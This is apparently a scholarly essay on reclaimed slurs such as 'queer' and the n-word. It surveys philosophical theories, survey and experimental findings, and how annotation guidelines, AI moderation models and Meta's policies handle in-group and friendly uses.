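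In Bianchi's example, two gay friends are discussing a new colleague, Tom, and one of them, Al, says he is sure that Tom is an f-word. Al seriously means that Tom is gay. He echoes only the derogatory part, a social norm that gay men deserve contempt, and lets his friend see that he thinks the norm is stupid or shameful. Al can mock the norm this way only if the word keeps its old meaning.

One of the three facts that any theory of reclamation has to fit is that reclaimed use is mostly limited to members of the group. Bianchi explains this by how irony works, without any rule about who may use which sense. Irony works only when hearers can tell that the speaker rejects what he repeats, and being gay is strong evidence that Al rejects homophobia. A straight man may reject it just as firmly, but he can't make that unmistakable, and someone who overhears him may think he means what he says.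 This explanation seems right but incomplete. It implies that the restriction should vanish when he is among old friends who know his views and are sure that nobody else is listening, but some of them would probably still mind his using the word.

Group members can also slur one another. Popa-Wyatt notes that less conspicuous gay men used certain slurs for openly flamboyant ones, perhaps sometimes derogatorily. Bianchi's account easily explains this, because on that account membership is only evidence of the speaker's attitude, and a gay man who sincerely expresses contempt isn't being ironic.

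Some outsiders can use some reclaimed words. Bianchi allows this when the circumstances make an outsider's attitude clear. Her example is academics' use of "queer", which she says the LGBT+ community authorised, but it fits her echoic theory badly because an academic with permission to say "queer" need not be mocking anyone. Cepollaro (2018), in *Negative or Positive?*, makes a similar point about people who take a "queer studies" class or enjoy "queer tango nights". They aren't being ironic, but just using the names of the class and the dances. Some in-group uses of the n-word lack irony too. The echoic theory works much better for the comedian Lea DeLaria, who calls herself by a homophobic slur with a swearword in front of it.

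Bianchi accepts that "gay" and "queer" are no longer used echoically and that their meanings may have changed. Her account therefore covers words whose reclaimed uses are still echoic, but it doesn't explain the others on its own.

To apply it, annotators would have to recognise irony, which people signal with tone of voice and facial expression as well as words. Nothing in "There's a new queer on the third floor" shows whether the author is mocking anybody. Annotators would probably infer the author's attitude from the author's identity, if they knew it, and would then be wrong about every group member who meant the insult.

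### Slurs that misfire

A wedding guest who pronounces the couple married has not married them, because she lacks the authority. Philosophers of language call requirements like this felicity conditions, and say that an act misfires when it fails to meet them. Popa-Wyatt thinks slurring has felicity conditions too. In the theory she developed with Jeremy Wyatt, a speaker who slurs someone assigns himself a dominant role in the conversation and his target a subordinate one. The effect often outlasts the conversation and affects the target's place in society. They argue that people take more offence the more unjust the resulting imbalance of power seems.

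For the assignment to succeed, the roles must be plausible. The speaker and target must have the right kind of power imbalance, and the slur must correctly identify the target as a member of the group. A lesbian who calls her gay neighbour queer doesn't fit the role of oppressor, so her remark may fail to subordinate him. When members repeatedly use the word this way, they weaken the old convention and make possible a new act, in which the group uses the same word to proudly give itself a powerful role.

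In Popa-Wyatt's best examples, one speaker uses the word as a slur and another reclaims it. Marchers at Pride chant "We're here, we're queer, get used to it", and a man on the pavement shouts "Queers!" at them. She thinks the chant prevails because the marchers outnumber him. In another example, a guest at an event remarks that at least there are no queers present, and a gay man answers, "I'm here, I'm queer, get used to it." Who prevails there depends partly on how everyone else reacts.

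She models the contest as a game in which each side gains or loses power. The first number in each cell is the bigot's payoff and the second is the group's.

| | Group labels itself proudly | Group stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Bigot slurs | −1, +1 or 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Bigot does not slur | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

In Popa-Wyatt's model, the group does better by labelling itself whatever the bigot does, and the bigot never does worse by slurring. If the group labels itself, his payoff is 0 or −1 when he slurs and −1 when he doesn't. If the group stays silent, his payoff is +1 when he slurs and 0 when he doesn't. Popa-Wyatt chose these payoffs to fit her examples, so they are not measurements. They still suggest why reclamation need not drive out the insult, and why both uses can appear in a single thread. An annotator who sees the replies one at a time, in random order, would have trouble telling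 the insulting uses from the reclaimed ones.

Some experimental evidence supports the link with power. As Popa-Wyatt reports, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues found in 2013 that people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur for their group. Observers also saw them and the group as more powerful, and came to see the word as less negative. These effects did not appear for "woman" or "straight", or when people thought the group had too little power. The results show that self-labelling can affect how powerful people seem, but they are also consistent with the view that the word has a second sense.

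In-group insults are harder for Popa-Wyatt to explain than for Bianchi. If slurs misfire between members of the target group, it should be hard for one gay man to slur another. Popa-Wyatt could reply that a man who passes as straight has enough power over a flamboyant one to make the roles plausible. Annotators would then have to compare the standing of two particular people, and a field that lists both as gay would mislead them.

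Jusińska cites the philosopher Cassie Herbert, who argues that how hearers take an attempt at reclamation determines what the speaker has done. If they take the word as an ordinary slur, it has that force, even though the speaker meant the opposite. Jusińska thinks sympathetic outsiders more often make a different mistake. They realise that the speaker means no insult, but take the word as neutral when she meant it defiantly. An annotator who made this mistake would still choose "not harmful", so checking the labels would not reveal it.

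In *Call me by my name*, Bianchi (2024) also examines what speakers do with slurs. She distinguishes assault, which typically aims a slur directly at the target, from propaganda, which typically uses a slur about the target to invite others to share the contempt. Slurs can also subordinate, as when a bar puts up a sign telling gay people to stay out. The colleague's post is about the newcomer but addressed to other people, so it is closer to propaganda. Annotators would miss it if their guideline covered only attacks on the person a post addresses.

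### A command turned around

On the warning theory, a slur is a description plus a command, so the word needs no second sense. When the colleague posts about a "new queer", he says that someone gay has moved in and adds, in effect, "Despise gay people for being gay!"

Members can subvert this command in two ways. Between friends it is ironic, so Al's remark about Tom amounts to "Tom is gay. Don't despise gay people for it!" At a Pride march it is sincere, and the marchers use it to show that contempt no longer hurts them, much as a boxer drops his guard and invites his opponent to hit harder. The speaker has to be a member because there is nothing brave about inviting contempt for someone else. Outsiders who later use the word proudly are repeating the gesture in solidarity.

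On this theory, irony is also an unreliable sign of reclamation, because Al might be joking about the description but not the command. If Tom is a notorious womaniser, Al could be using the f-word to mean that Tom is obviously not gay, while still expressing contempt for gay men. An annotator who correctly marked the remark as ironic would then be wrong to infer that the word was reclaimed.

This theory, too, has trouble explaining ordinary use. It implies that "queer" on a university's staff survey still literally contains an order to despise people, and presumably that the university repeats the order to show solidarity with them. It is simpler to suppose that the word no longer contains the order.

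### Offence and derogation

On several of these accounts, a friendly use of a slur can still hurt. In *The Instability of Slurs*, Davis and McCready (2020) explain this by proposing that a slur both classes someone as a member of a group and invokes a complex of historical facts and social attitudes about that group. On their account, offence comes from the invoked material's impact on the listener, while derogation comes from what people infer about the speaker's attitudes and intentions.

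Antony describes a neighbour who told her and her husband, who is Jewish, about a deal he had made, using a verb for haggling that derives from the word "Jew". His face showed that he had only just noticed the connection. He apologised, and they believed him. What the verb invokes did not depend on his intentions, but his evident shock changed what his listeners could infer about him. The remark could still offend, but there was little reason left to call it derogatory.

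When bigots use slurs among themselves, no one present minds, and everyone correctly infers contempt. *No Harm Still Foul* explains why slurring is wrong even when it hurts no one. A platform that acted only when someone was hurt would never act on such a conversation.

A yes/no "toxic" label can't record both whether a post is derogatory and whether it is offensive, because there are four possible combinations and the label has only two values. If annotators mark a post toxic when it is either derogatory or offensive, the neighbour's remark and the bigots' conversation get the same label, even though the bigots' conversation needs moderation and the neighbour perhaps needs a quiet word. If they mark a post toxic only when it is both, the bigots' conversation passes as harmless. And if the guideline leaves "toxic" undefined, one annotator may report her own reaction while another judges the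 author. They would then seem to disagree about the post when they had answered different questions.

Asking annotators separately about derogation and offence would fix this, but neither question is simple to answer. On Davis and McCready's account, even derogation depends on inference, so an annotator who knows less about the author may infer a different attitude. Offence is hard to judge because one annotator's reaction can't stand in for the audience's. Davis and McCready add that whether a word counts as a slur depends partly on a person's ideological commitments. They discuss "terf", a label for feminists whose views on trans people its users reject, as a controversial case.

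### Echo first, a new sense later

Jusińska thinks the echoic and two-sense theories describe different stages of the same process. She expands Jeshion's four stages into six:

1. The slur has its old, derogatory conventions.
2. Members echo the derogation and reject it. The meaning has not changed yet.
3. Members begin to identify themselves with this mocking or angry use, which starts a new convention.
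4. Other members imitate them, and the new convention takes hold.
5. Outsiders notice it. They may adopt it, recognise it without adopting it, or turn it into something else.
6. The old and new conventions either exist side by side, or the new one replaces the old.

The process can stall at any stage. Several new meanings may also develop in different communities of practice, and perhaps only one will reach the wider public.

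Jusińska's account answers an objection to each side. Jeshion objects that irony leaves a slur's power as a weapon intact, so it can't explain how the word ever becomes harmless. Jusińska agrees, but irony is only the second stage of her account. She objects in turn that Jeshion's new convention needs a source, and for "queer" she finds it in activists' angry echo of the insult. The 1990 flyer "Queers Read This", which Popa-Wyatt quotes, supports her by calling "queer" "a sly and ironic weapon" to steal from the homophobe. That is hard to reconcile with Jeshion's claim that pride reclamation is direct and sincere from the start, though one flyer can't show what most early users had in mind.

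If Jusińska is right, no single theory fits every word in a guideline. Annotators should look for irony when a slur is at the second stage, but at the last stage they can choose between senses, and the speaker's group membership may hardly matter. A post's date helps to identify the stage, since annotators need to ask different questions about a use of "queer" from 1985 and one from last week. But the date is a rough guide, because two communities can be at different stages in the same year. Using her theory this way is also somewhat circular, because a designer has to know how a community uses a word to tell what stage it has reached, and the labels were meant to provide that information.

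### What each theory needs to know

The table lists what an annotator would need to apply each theory, including the theories on which the reclaimed word has a second sense. "Yes" means that annotators can't apply the theory without the field in at least some cases, and "clue" means that the field helps them judge something else. Attitude is the speaker's contempt, warmth or defiance, and the target is whoever the speaker applies the word to.

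| Theory | Speaker's membership | Audience | Attitude | Target | Hearers' acceptance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride and insular senses (Jeshion) | For insular words | Clue | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Hidden "we" (Ritchie) | Yes | Clue | Yes | – | For exceptions | – |
| Speaker's standing (Cepollaro) | Clue | Yes | Clue | – | Yes | Yes |
| Group's permission (Valtonen) | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
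| Custom (Lo Guercio and Carranza) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Spoken and written forms (Stojnić and Lepore) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Community of practice (Anderson) | Yes, of the community | Clue | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Echo (Bianchi) | Clue | Clue | Yes | – | Clue | Yes |
| Role assignment (Popa-Wyatt) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clue |
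| Warning theory | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Offence and derogation (Davis and McCready) | Clue | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Clue |
| Echo, then a new sense (Jusińska) | Yes | Clue | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

Suppose four people post "There's a new queer on the third floor" this week: the lesbian, her hostile colleague, a straight neighbour who is pleased about the newcomer, and a gay man who despises anyone who calls themselves queer. The text and the target are the same each time.

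A scheme that records only whether the speaker belongs to the group puts the lesbian in the same category as the resentful gay man, and the colleague in the same category as the friendly neighbour. Recording the speaker's attitude as well separates all four. Most of the theories give the same account of three of them. The lesbian's use is reclaimed, and the colleague and the gay man are both derogating the newcomer. Prohibitionism is an exception, because it gives no grounds for objecting to the gay man's use if he is exempt from the ban.

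The theories disagree about the neighbour even when both fields are filled in. Jeshion would say he is using a sense open to everyone. Ritchie's hidden "we" would exclude him, although she makes an exception for "queer" itself. Cepollaro would ask whether his readers accept that he means well, and Valtonen whether the group has opened the word to outsiders. Jusińska would consider the date, because he is probably using a convention that outsiders have adopted if he wrote this week, but could not have been in 1985.

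The audience field matters most for offence, because the lesbian's post may still hurt the older gay man who remembers "queer" as a playground insult. A scheme would have to record his reaction separately from her attitude. A platform usually stores the date of a post, and it may also record who saw it and how they replied. It does not record what the author felt, so annotators have to infer the attitude from whatever else they are shown.

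## How reclaimed use varies between words, communities and generations

Whether a straight neighbour can say "queer" in a friendly way is partly a question about usage. Philosophers have mostly answered it with their own examples, while linguists and psychologists have studied what people say and how others react. The results of these studies differ so much from word to word that annotators following a guideline modelled on "queer" would misread many everyday uses of the n-word.

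### "Queer" before and after 1990

Brontsema (2004), in *A Queer Revolution*, follows "queer" through the twentieth century. She relies on the writings of historians and activists and does not count uses, so she can show what the word meant to different people but not how many people used it in each sense.

In New York in the 1910s and 1920s, many masculine, mostly middle-class men who had sex with men called themselves "queer". The name set them apart from "fairies", who were effeminate and easier to notice, though straight people used both words for both groups. By the Second World War, younger men had switched to "gay" and regarded "queer" as an insult. When Queer Nation took up the word in 1990, this time the people who objected tended to be older and had suffered from it, while most supporters had never had it used against them.

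People's attitudes to "queer" seem to depend on how they heard the word when they were young, rather than on age itself. A guideline that warns about "older users" will go out of date as people who were twenty in 1990 become the older users.

A British survey found less of a generation gap than this history suggests. Edmondson (2022), in *Word Norms and Measures of Linguistic Reclamation for LGBTQ+ Slurs*, asked 155 people to rate 41 slurs for properties such as offensiveness, and to say how often they used each word positively or heard others do so. For "queer", respondents under 30 differed significantly from older respondents only in having learned the word later. But the sample was poorly suited to detecting a gap. Only 27 respondents were 50 or older, nearly half the sample was straight, and the older group started at 30, so a 35-year-old in it would have been a small child when Queer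 Nation began.

In *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, Marra, Ferrando and colleagues surveyed 279 people in Italy and found that younger and LGBT+ respondents were more familiar with reclaimed language and more accepting of it. Most respondents agreed that members of the targeted group have a stronger claim to use these words, but they disagreed about which speakers and settings were acceptable.

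### What people want from reclamation

Brontsema distinguishes three aims that people can have in reclaiming a word:

- **Value reversal** turns an insult into something positive.
- **Neutralization** takes away the word's power to hurt, and with it any power to inspire pride.
- **Stigma exploitation** keeps the insult audible so that the speaker can confront the people who use it.

Whether a reclamation has succeeded depends on its aim. The television programme *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy* used "queer" as a fashionable synonym for "gay". That is a success if the aim was to neutralize the word, but a failure by the standards of Queer Nation, which chose it because it was confrontational.

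The three aims also produce different-looking posts, so a guideline needs examples of each. Annotators could easily mark the angry ones as harmful.

Brontsema also suggests that reclaiming "queer" may have revived it as an insult. She argues that other slurs had largely replaced it and that some younger people hardly knew it until activists brought it back. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with a 1990 encyclopedia she quotes, which calls "queer" the most popular term of abuse for homosexuals. Perhaps each account was true of different people. The insult and the self-description have coexisted since then, and the self-description is still disputed. The Advocate's *23 Words The Queer Community Has Reclaimed (and Some We Haven't)* (2017, updated 2025) describes daily arguments on social media about whether "we" are gay people or queer people.

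### The n-word in African American English

The n-word without its final "r" has a much wider range of uses than "queer". In *Grammatical Reanalysis and the multiple N-words in African American English*, Jones and Hall (2019) identify twelve distinct n-words, only one of which is the racial slur. They took their examples from friends and family, barbershops and streets in Harlem, Philadelphia and Washington, films, television and social media. The table lists some of the twelve, with N standing for the form without the "r".

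| Form | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| "a N", said of oneself | "I" or "me" |
| "my N" in address, run together as one word | A polite way to address someone |
| "N" alone in address | A less deferential way to address someone |
| "my N" plus a name | "My friend" so-and-so |
| "that N" plus a name | Introduces a person whom hearers should know |
| "this N" plus a name | The same, with exasperation or derision |
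| "N" alone, about someone already mentioned | Close to "he" |
| The form with the "r" | The racial slur |

Some speakers say the equivalent of "a N haven't ate all day", using the verb form that goes with "I" instead of the "hasn't" that an ordinary noun would take. Jones and Hall conclude that for these speakers "a N" has become a pronoun. A person who uses it to say that he is hungry isn't expressing pride, affection or irony, so annotators who look for an attitude will find none.

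The r-less form can also refer to someone or something other than a Black person. Jones and Hall found speakers using it for the comedian Ellen DeGeneres, a dog and a wasp. *White individuals on average react positively to a Black person referring to them with the n-word* (PsyPost, 2020) reports an experiment in which 211 Black participants judged the r-less form less derogatory and more friendly than "cracker" when a Black speaker used it for a white person.

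Dorn and colleagues use a slur's neutral counterpart to define its in-group. This rule is hard to apply to the r-less form of the n-word, which Jones and Hall say now means roughly "guy". Taken literally, the rule would make guys the in-group, so a white man could use the word freely. The relevant in-group here is the community that speaks this way, not the people the word describes.

When the speaker belongs to the community, a spelling without the "r" gives annotators good evidence, but not proof, that the word is not the slur. Jones and Hall acknowledge that the slur can sound the same as the r-less form. Brontsema quotes Geneva Smitherman's list of seven in-group uses, one of which is derogatory, much like the out-group's use.

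Mistakes in the other direction also have consequences. In 2014 the National Football League fined the quarterback Colin Kaepernick $11,025 for saying the word to Lamarr Houston, an opposing player. Houston later said that he had not felt insulted and called it more of a "cultural thing". Jones and Hall use the case to argue that blanket bans punish Black speakers for their own dialect. But their study was not designed to measure how common each form is, and they leave open which varieties of African American English have these forms.

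"Reclamation" may not be the right name for what happened to the n-word. The linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, quoted by the University of Calgary (2017), says that enslaved Africans used it for themselves and their companions in the struggle to survive. Jones and Hall cite similar evidence of neutral use from the nineteenth century. If that is right, Black speakers' own use developed alongside the insult, whereas Queer Nation took over an established one. A definition of reclamation in which the target group *starts* using a slur positively at some point therefore fits "queer" much better than the n-word.

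### Arguments over whether to use it

Many Black people object to the n-word in any form. The philosopher Lynne Tirrell calls people on this side "absolutists" and their opponents "reclaimers". Popa-Wyatt applies this distinction to the n-word and cites Randall Kennedy as a defender of in-group use. Kennedy argues that Black speakers have taken the word from white supremacists and turned it into something positive, just as other groups have thrown slurs back at the people who used them. He describes this as "roping off cultural turf".

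Some critics object to the effects of in-group use, and others to its meaning. Kennedy reports critics who condemn even playful and affectionate uses as self-defeating because they make the word seem acceptable to white listeners. These critics can accept his account of what the speaker means and still object to the effects. H. Lewis Smith, whom Jones and Hall quote, goes further and says that dropping the "r" changes the word's pronunciation but not its meaning. The writer Jabari Asim also criticizes in-group use.

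Smith's claim is partly about language, and the evidence is against that part. Jones and Hall show that the two forms differ grammatically and that many speakers consistently keep them apart. But these findings don't address the objection from the first group of critics, because a word can work as a pronoun and still do harm when outsiders copy it.

An annotator who thinks nobody should say a reclaimed word in public may label a tweet containing it "harmful", even if she reads the tweet as a friendly greeting. To keep that opinion out of the harm label, the guidelines would need a separate question about whether the word should be allowed.

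### The t-word

Reclamation of the t-word, a slur for trans people, is usually considered to have largely failed, though the evidence is thin. In Edmondson's survey, slurs that people more often used or heard positively tended to be rated less offensive. Where straight and non-straight respondents differed significantly, the straight ones found every slur more offensive except the t-word. Non-straight respondents knew that word better and found it more offensive. Respondents under 30 also found it more offensive than older ones did, even though they had learned it at a younger age.

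The difference by age is fairly convincing (p = 0.001). The difference by sexual identity is less convincing, with p = 0.04 for offensiveness, because Edmondson ran 1,722 such tests. About 86 would be significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, although Edmondson found 378.

However, about 90% of the respondents were not trans, and Edmondson had too few trans respondents to analyse separately. The ratings show that younger and non-straight people, most of them cisgender (not trans), have become wary of the word, but not what trans people call each other. A few trans friends could be using it affectionately while people around them grow more careful.

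The survey gives another reason to record membership separately for each word. Older respondents were more likely to say they used the t-word positively about other people. Most of them were cisgender, so these uses probably came from outsiders who meant to be friendly.

### Experiments on who says it

The surveys compare words, whereas experiments can compare speakers. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky et al., 2013) reports ten experiments on people who label themselves with a slur. People were more willing to label themselves this way when their group had power, but having power as individuals did not make them more willing. This fits some of the history. Popa-Wyatt notes that the first recorded public uses of the n-word as a self-label include some from after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and that gay people openly adopted "queer" as a group only after they had won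 some acceptance.

Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2023), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, studied how calling yourself a slur differs from being called one by another member of your group. (Mauro Bianchi is a psychologist, not the philosopher Claudia Bianchi, who proposed the echoic theory.) In their second study, 99 gay men each recalled three occasions: one when he had used a homophobic slur for himself, one when another gay man had used one for him, and one when a heterosexual man had. They rated how negative the word felt and how powerful they felt, from 1 to 7. The researchers also classified the men's descriptions of what had happened.

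| Who used the slur | Negativity | Felt power | Described as insult or stigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 3.58 | 5.55 | 12% |
| Another gay man | 4.04 | 4.25 | 25% |
| A heterosexual man | 6.30 | 2.46 | 91% |

On average, a slur felt much less bad when it came from another gay man, but it did not feel good, since the rating of 4.04 is the middle of the scale. A quarter of those occasions involved an insult, stigma or an attack, so an annotator who assumed that every in-group use was friendly would have mislabelled them.

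Two features of the design probably make the difference between speakers look larger than it is. The men chose which slur to recall, so some may have compared a friend's "queer" with a stranger's f-word, which mixes the effects of speaker and word. The study also screened out 235 of the 340 people who opened it because they had not experienced all three situations. This excluded gay men who never use slurs and whose friends don't either, and they might react more negatively to a friend's use.

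Later studies of observers only partly fit Galinsky and colleagues' finding that self-labellers seem more powerful. Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels for Lesbian Women and Gay Men*, had 276 people read about someone who used a descriptive label, "queer" or a slur for themselves. Using the slur made a gay man seem less able to act for himself, but a lesbian's choice of label did not affect how powerful she seemed. Kellogg Insight's *To reclaim a slur or reject it* describes experiments in which observers thought better of the word after someone reclaimed it but liked that person less.

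*Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026) reports three experiments, with 489, 242 and 181 participants, in which exposure to reclaimed homophobic language desensitized members of the majority. This gives some support to the critics who fear what outsiders will learn from in-group use. The speaker's use is still not derogatory, so a platform that acted on this finding would restrict friendly posts because of their effect on third parties.

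### Terms that are not slurs

For some disputed identity terms, which community's standard applies matters more than who is speaking. Suppose a Black teacher in the United States put "Negro history" on a syllabus in 1955 and used the same heading in 1975. The teacher is in the in-group both times. In 1955 "Negro" was a normal term of self-reference, but by 1975 many readers would have found it outdated or worse, because Black Power activists had argued since the late 1960s that it suggested docility and acceptance of the status quo.

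Unlike the n-word, "Black" became acceptable for white speakers as well as Black ones. The linguist Arthur Spears recalls that before the civil rights movement, "Black" was the worst thing you could call an African American. Then activists adopted it, and white people noticed that it had become acceptable and started using it instead of "Negro". Brontsema regrets this, because the activists had meant something more radical than a new polite term.

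"African American" differs from reclaimed terms in that it had no history as an insult. Brontsema credits Ramona Edelin, the president of the National Urban Coalition, with coining it in 1988, and Jesse Jackson with making it famous. Its supporters preferred it to "Black" because it referred to heritage rather than only to colour.

Communities can apply different standards even within a single decade. Jones and Hall describe research by Sonja Lanehart and Ayesha Malik in which many teenage speakers of African American English thought that the taboo "n-word" was "negro", and participants considered the r-less form completely inoffensive. A guideline that listed "Negro" as merely dated and the r-less form as a slur would have reversed those teenagers' ranking of the two words.

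"Gay" once divided people in the same way. Effeminate men in New York began using it as a code word in the 1920s. Many men who called themselves "queer" avoided it because they associated it with flamboyance, but younger men did not make that association. All of them were in the in-group, so a field for the speaker's membership would have been "yes" for all of them and would not have explained why they disagreed about the word.

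These histories show that standards differ, but not what share of a community held each standard. For a term in dispute today, such as "Latinx" (a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina"), a designer would need a recent survey of the people the term names, because the most prominent speakers may not be typical.

### Entries instead of a list

An entry in a guideline should specify the word, its form, the community, the place and the date, because a single list of reclaimed words could only include or exclude "queer", each form of the n-word and "Black". Entries based on the evidence above might look like this:

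| Word and form | Community | Place and date | Usual reading | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "queer" | Masculine gay men | New York, 1920s | Self-description | Straight people also used it for "fairies" |
| "queer" | Queer Nation | New York, 1990 | Defiant self-description | Many older gay people heard only the insult |
| n-word without the "r" | Many speakers of African American English | US cities, 2010s | "Guy", "I" or a form of address | Can still be an insult |
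| t-word | Mostly cisgender people | England, by 2022 | Offensive, especially to people under 30 | Says little about trans people's own use |
| "Negro" | Black Power activists | United States, late 1960s | Suggests docility | An ordinary self-description a decade earlier |

An entry gives annotators a starting assumption, which they can revise after reading the rest of a post. It also needs a review date, since a community's usage can change within a few years. Someone also has to decide how finely to divide communities, because a single entry for all gay men would hide their disagreement over "queer", while writing one for every group of friends would be impossible. A reasonable compromise is to split an entry only where there is evidence that two groups read the same use differently, as Brontsema's older and younger readers did.

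## Writing the rule: how labelling guidelines treat reclaimed words

Even annotators who know that many gay people use "queer" warmly need a rule for labelling that use. Some published guidelines and moderation policies don't mention reclaimed use. Others exempt it based on who is speaking, what the speaker intends, or the type of use, such as describing oneself or quoting someone. Each exemption depends on a different fact about the post, which annotators often don't have.

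### Definitions that leave reclaimed use out

In early 2025, Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition concerns offence because it depends on how other people react, and it sets no condition on the speaker. It also doesn't specify who "someone" is. When the lesbian posts "There's a new queer on the third floor", her friends won't leave, but an older gay man might. Under a literal reading of the definition, one such reader is enough to make her post toxic.

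Developers of AI moderation models tend to define hate by what the content expresses or does. Chance and Chang compare the policies behind four of these models:

| Model | Developer | What the hate policy covers | A friendly in-group use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for personal characteristics | Allowed, if the model sees that it is friendly |
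| Omni-Moderation | OpenAI | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race or sexual orientation | Allowed, if the model sees that it is friendly |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Attacks on identity, including racial slurs, but not positive references to a protected group | Fits both the ban and the permission |
| WildGuard | Allen AI | "Toxic Language & Hate Speech", with no definition | Undecided |

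Llama Guard 3 takes its wording from a list of hazards by MLCommons, a consortium whose working group included companies, academics and civil society organisations. Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading of this wording permits reclaimed slurs, because a speaker who greets a friend with one isn't demeaning anyone. That seems right, but the model has to infer it. ShieldGemma's policy is harder to apply, since a Black user's friendly use of the n-word is both a racial slur and a positive reference to a protected group. To resolve this in one of their tests, Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

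One advantage of a policy without an exemption is that it covers abuse between members of the same group. If a gay man uses the f-word to humiliate another gay man, he demeans him, and the MLCommons wording does not excuse the speaker because he is gay himself.

### Exempting members of the group

*Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) presents a guideline written specifically for slurs. The researchers collected 40,000 Reddit comments containing the f-word, the n-word or the t-word, and discarded 189 as noise. Two annotators, paired to be as demographically different as possible, labelled each comment, and the researchers settled disagreements. The guideline has four main categories and twelve subcategories, counting homonyms as one.

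| Category | Definition | Subcategories | Comments | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Conveys contempt for a person or group | Attribution, community focus, stand-alone slur, sexualization, self-deprecation | 20,531 | 9% |
| Appropriative | Someone from the targeted group uses the word for a non-derogatory purpose, and it loses its derogatory force | Reclamation | 553 | 68% |
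| Neither | Anyone uses the word for some other non-derogatory purpose, and it keeps its force | Counter speech, quotation, discussion, recollection, sarcasm | 16,729 | 35% |
| Homonym | The word has an unrelated meaning, such as a car's transmission | – | 1,998 | 32% |

The guideline combines an exemption for appropriative use, which depends on who is speaking, with one for quoting a slur or objecting to it, which anyone can do. Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm also makes exemptions based on the speaker, since most of its criteria apply only to out-group authors.

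Overall agreement was respectable, with a kappa of 0.60, but the annotators disagreed about two thirds of the comments that were finally labelled appropriative. One likely reason is that the category requires the author to belong to the targeted group, and comments often don't reveal whether the author does. The researchers took 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum that describes itself as a parody for trans people, and relabelled them after reading each author's history and the rest of the thread. Their labels differed from the annotators' on 44 of them. In one, a transgender poster had joked about being stuck in "[t-slur] reality". Satire is unusually hard to read, so the error rate for derogatory labels elsewhere is probably lower.

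The definition of appropriative use also assumes one side of a philosophical dispute. On Claudia Bianchi's echoic account, a gay man who mocks homophobes by using the f-word relies on his audience hearing the old insult. He belongs to the group and isn't derogating anyone, but the word keeps its force, so his comment meets only part of the definition. An annotator could reasonably label it sarcasm instead.

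Only about 20 of the more than 13,000 comments in the corpus use the n-word in a reclaimed way. This probably reflects the search terms more than the community, because Kurrek and colleagues searched for the form with the final "r", and the friendly uses that Jones and Hall describe mostly lack it. Annotators can't apply even a good category to posts that the search left out.

### Exempting clear intentions

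Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans describing or negatively targeting people with slurs. As of October 2026, it makes an exception when people use a slur "self-referentially or in an empowering way" and their intention is clear. If their intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. People may also repeat a slur to condemn or report it.

It's uncertain whether the lesbian's post qualifies. She is talking about a neighbour, so her use isn't self-referential, and passing on news is not obviously empowering. Meta's policy also differs from Kurrek and colleagues' guideline on self-deprecation. If a gay man posts that he looks like an f-word, Meta would presumably allow it because the use is self-referential, but under Kurrek and colleagues' guideline it is derogatory.

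The Oversight Board, a panel that can overturn Meta's moderation decisions on appeal, has repeatedly found that reviewers misapply the exception. Its *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture, which posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. The user said in the caption that they had been called one of these words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth confirmed the removal.

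Meta's policy at the time required people to indicate their intent clearly, and this user had done so in two languages. Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because it didn't require moderators to record their reasons. Their guidance was in English, and the Board recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects the moderators used.

A 2025 case shows a more basic problem, which is that reviewers may not see the context they need to apply a rule. In the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a user posted a poem across eight images, attacking the government and people who wouldn't protest against it. The second image contained slurs for gay men and trans women. Meta's software sent only that image to a reviewer, who removed it, and another reviewer rejected the user's appeal. The Board concluded that it was virtually impossible for a reviewer to recognise the use of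 the slurs as permissible without the other seven images.

Meta also told the Board that it doesn't ask reviewers to infer intent, although they may consider it when it is "clear on the face of the content". Its example was a post whose author says they denounce the use of a slur. Few friendly uses could meet that standard, because friends who greet each other with a reclaimed word don't normally say that they are reclaiming it. A reviewer who followed the example closely would therefore protect mainly activists who write about reclamation.

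Meta's specialists seem to read the exception more generously than its reviewers do. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta restored after the Board asked about them:

| Where | What the user posted | Meta's reason for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | A podcast clip in which a drag queen describes her own walk and clothes with a slur for gay men | Self-referential |
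| Germany | A video by a Turkish speaker in Berlin who calls himself or herself by a similar slur | Self-referential |
| Ecuador | An affectionate comment to a friend, using a slur for Indigenous and mestizo people | The word is often endearing there |
| United States | A rap battle in which a white rapper replaces a Black rapper's n-word with "cracker" | Self-referential, with phrases like "one of my" |
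| India | A video about a nineteenth-century revolutionary, using a caste name that is also a slur | Raises awareness of Dalit history |

The comment from Ecuador is neither about its author nor obviously empowering. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* accordingly lists more permitted uses, including slurs in "a positive context". That wording would allow the lesbian's post if the reviewer could tell it was positive, but a reviewer who had only the policy's published wording might still remove it.

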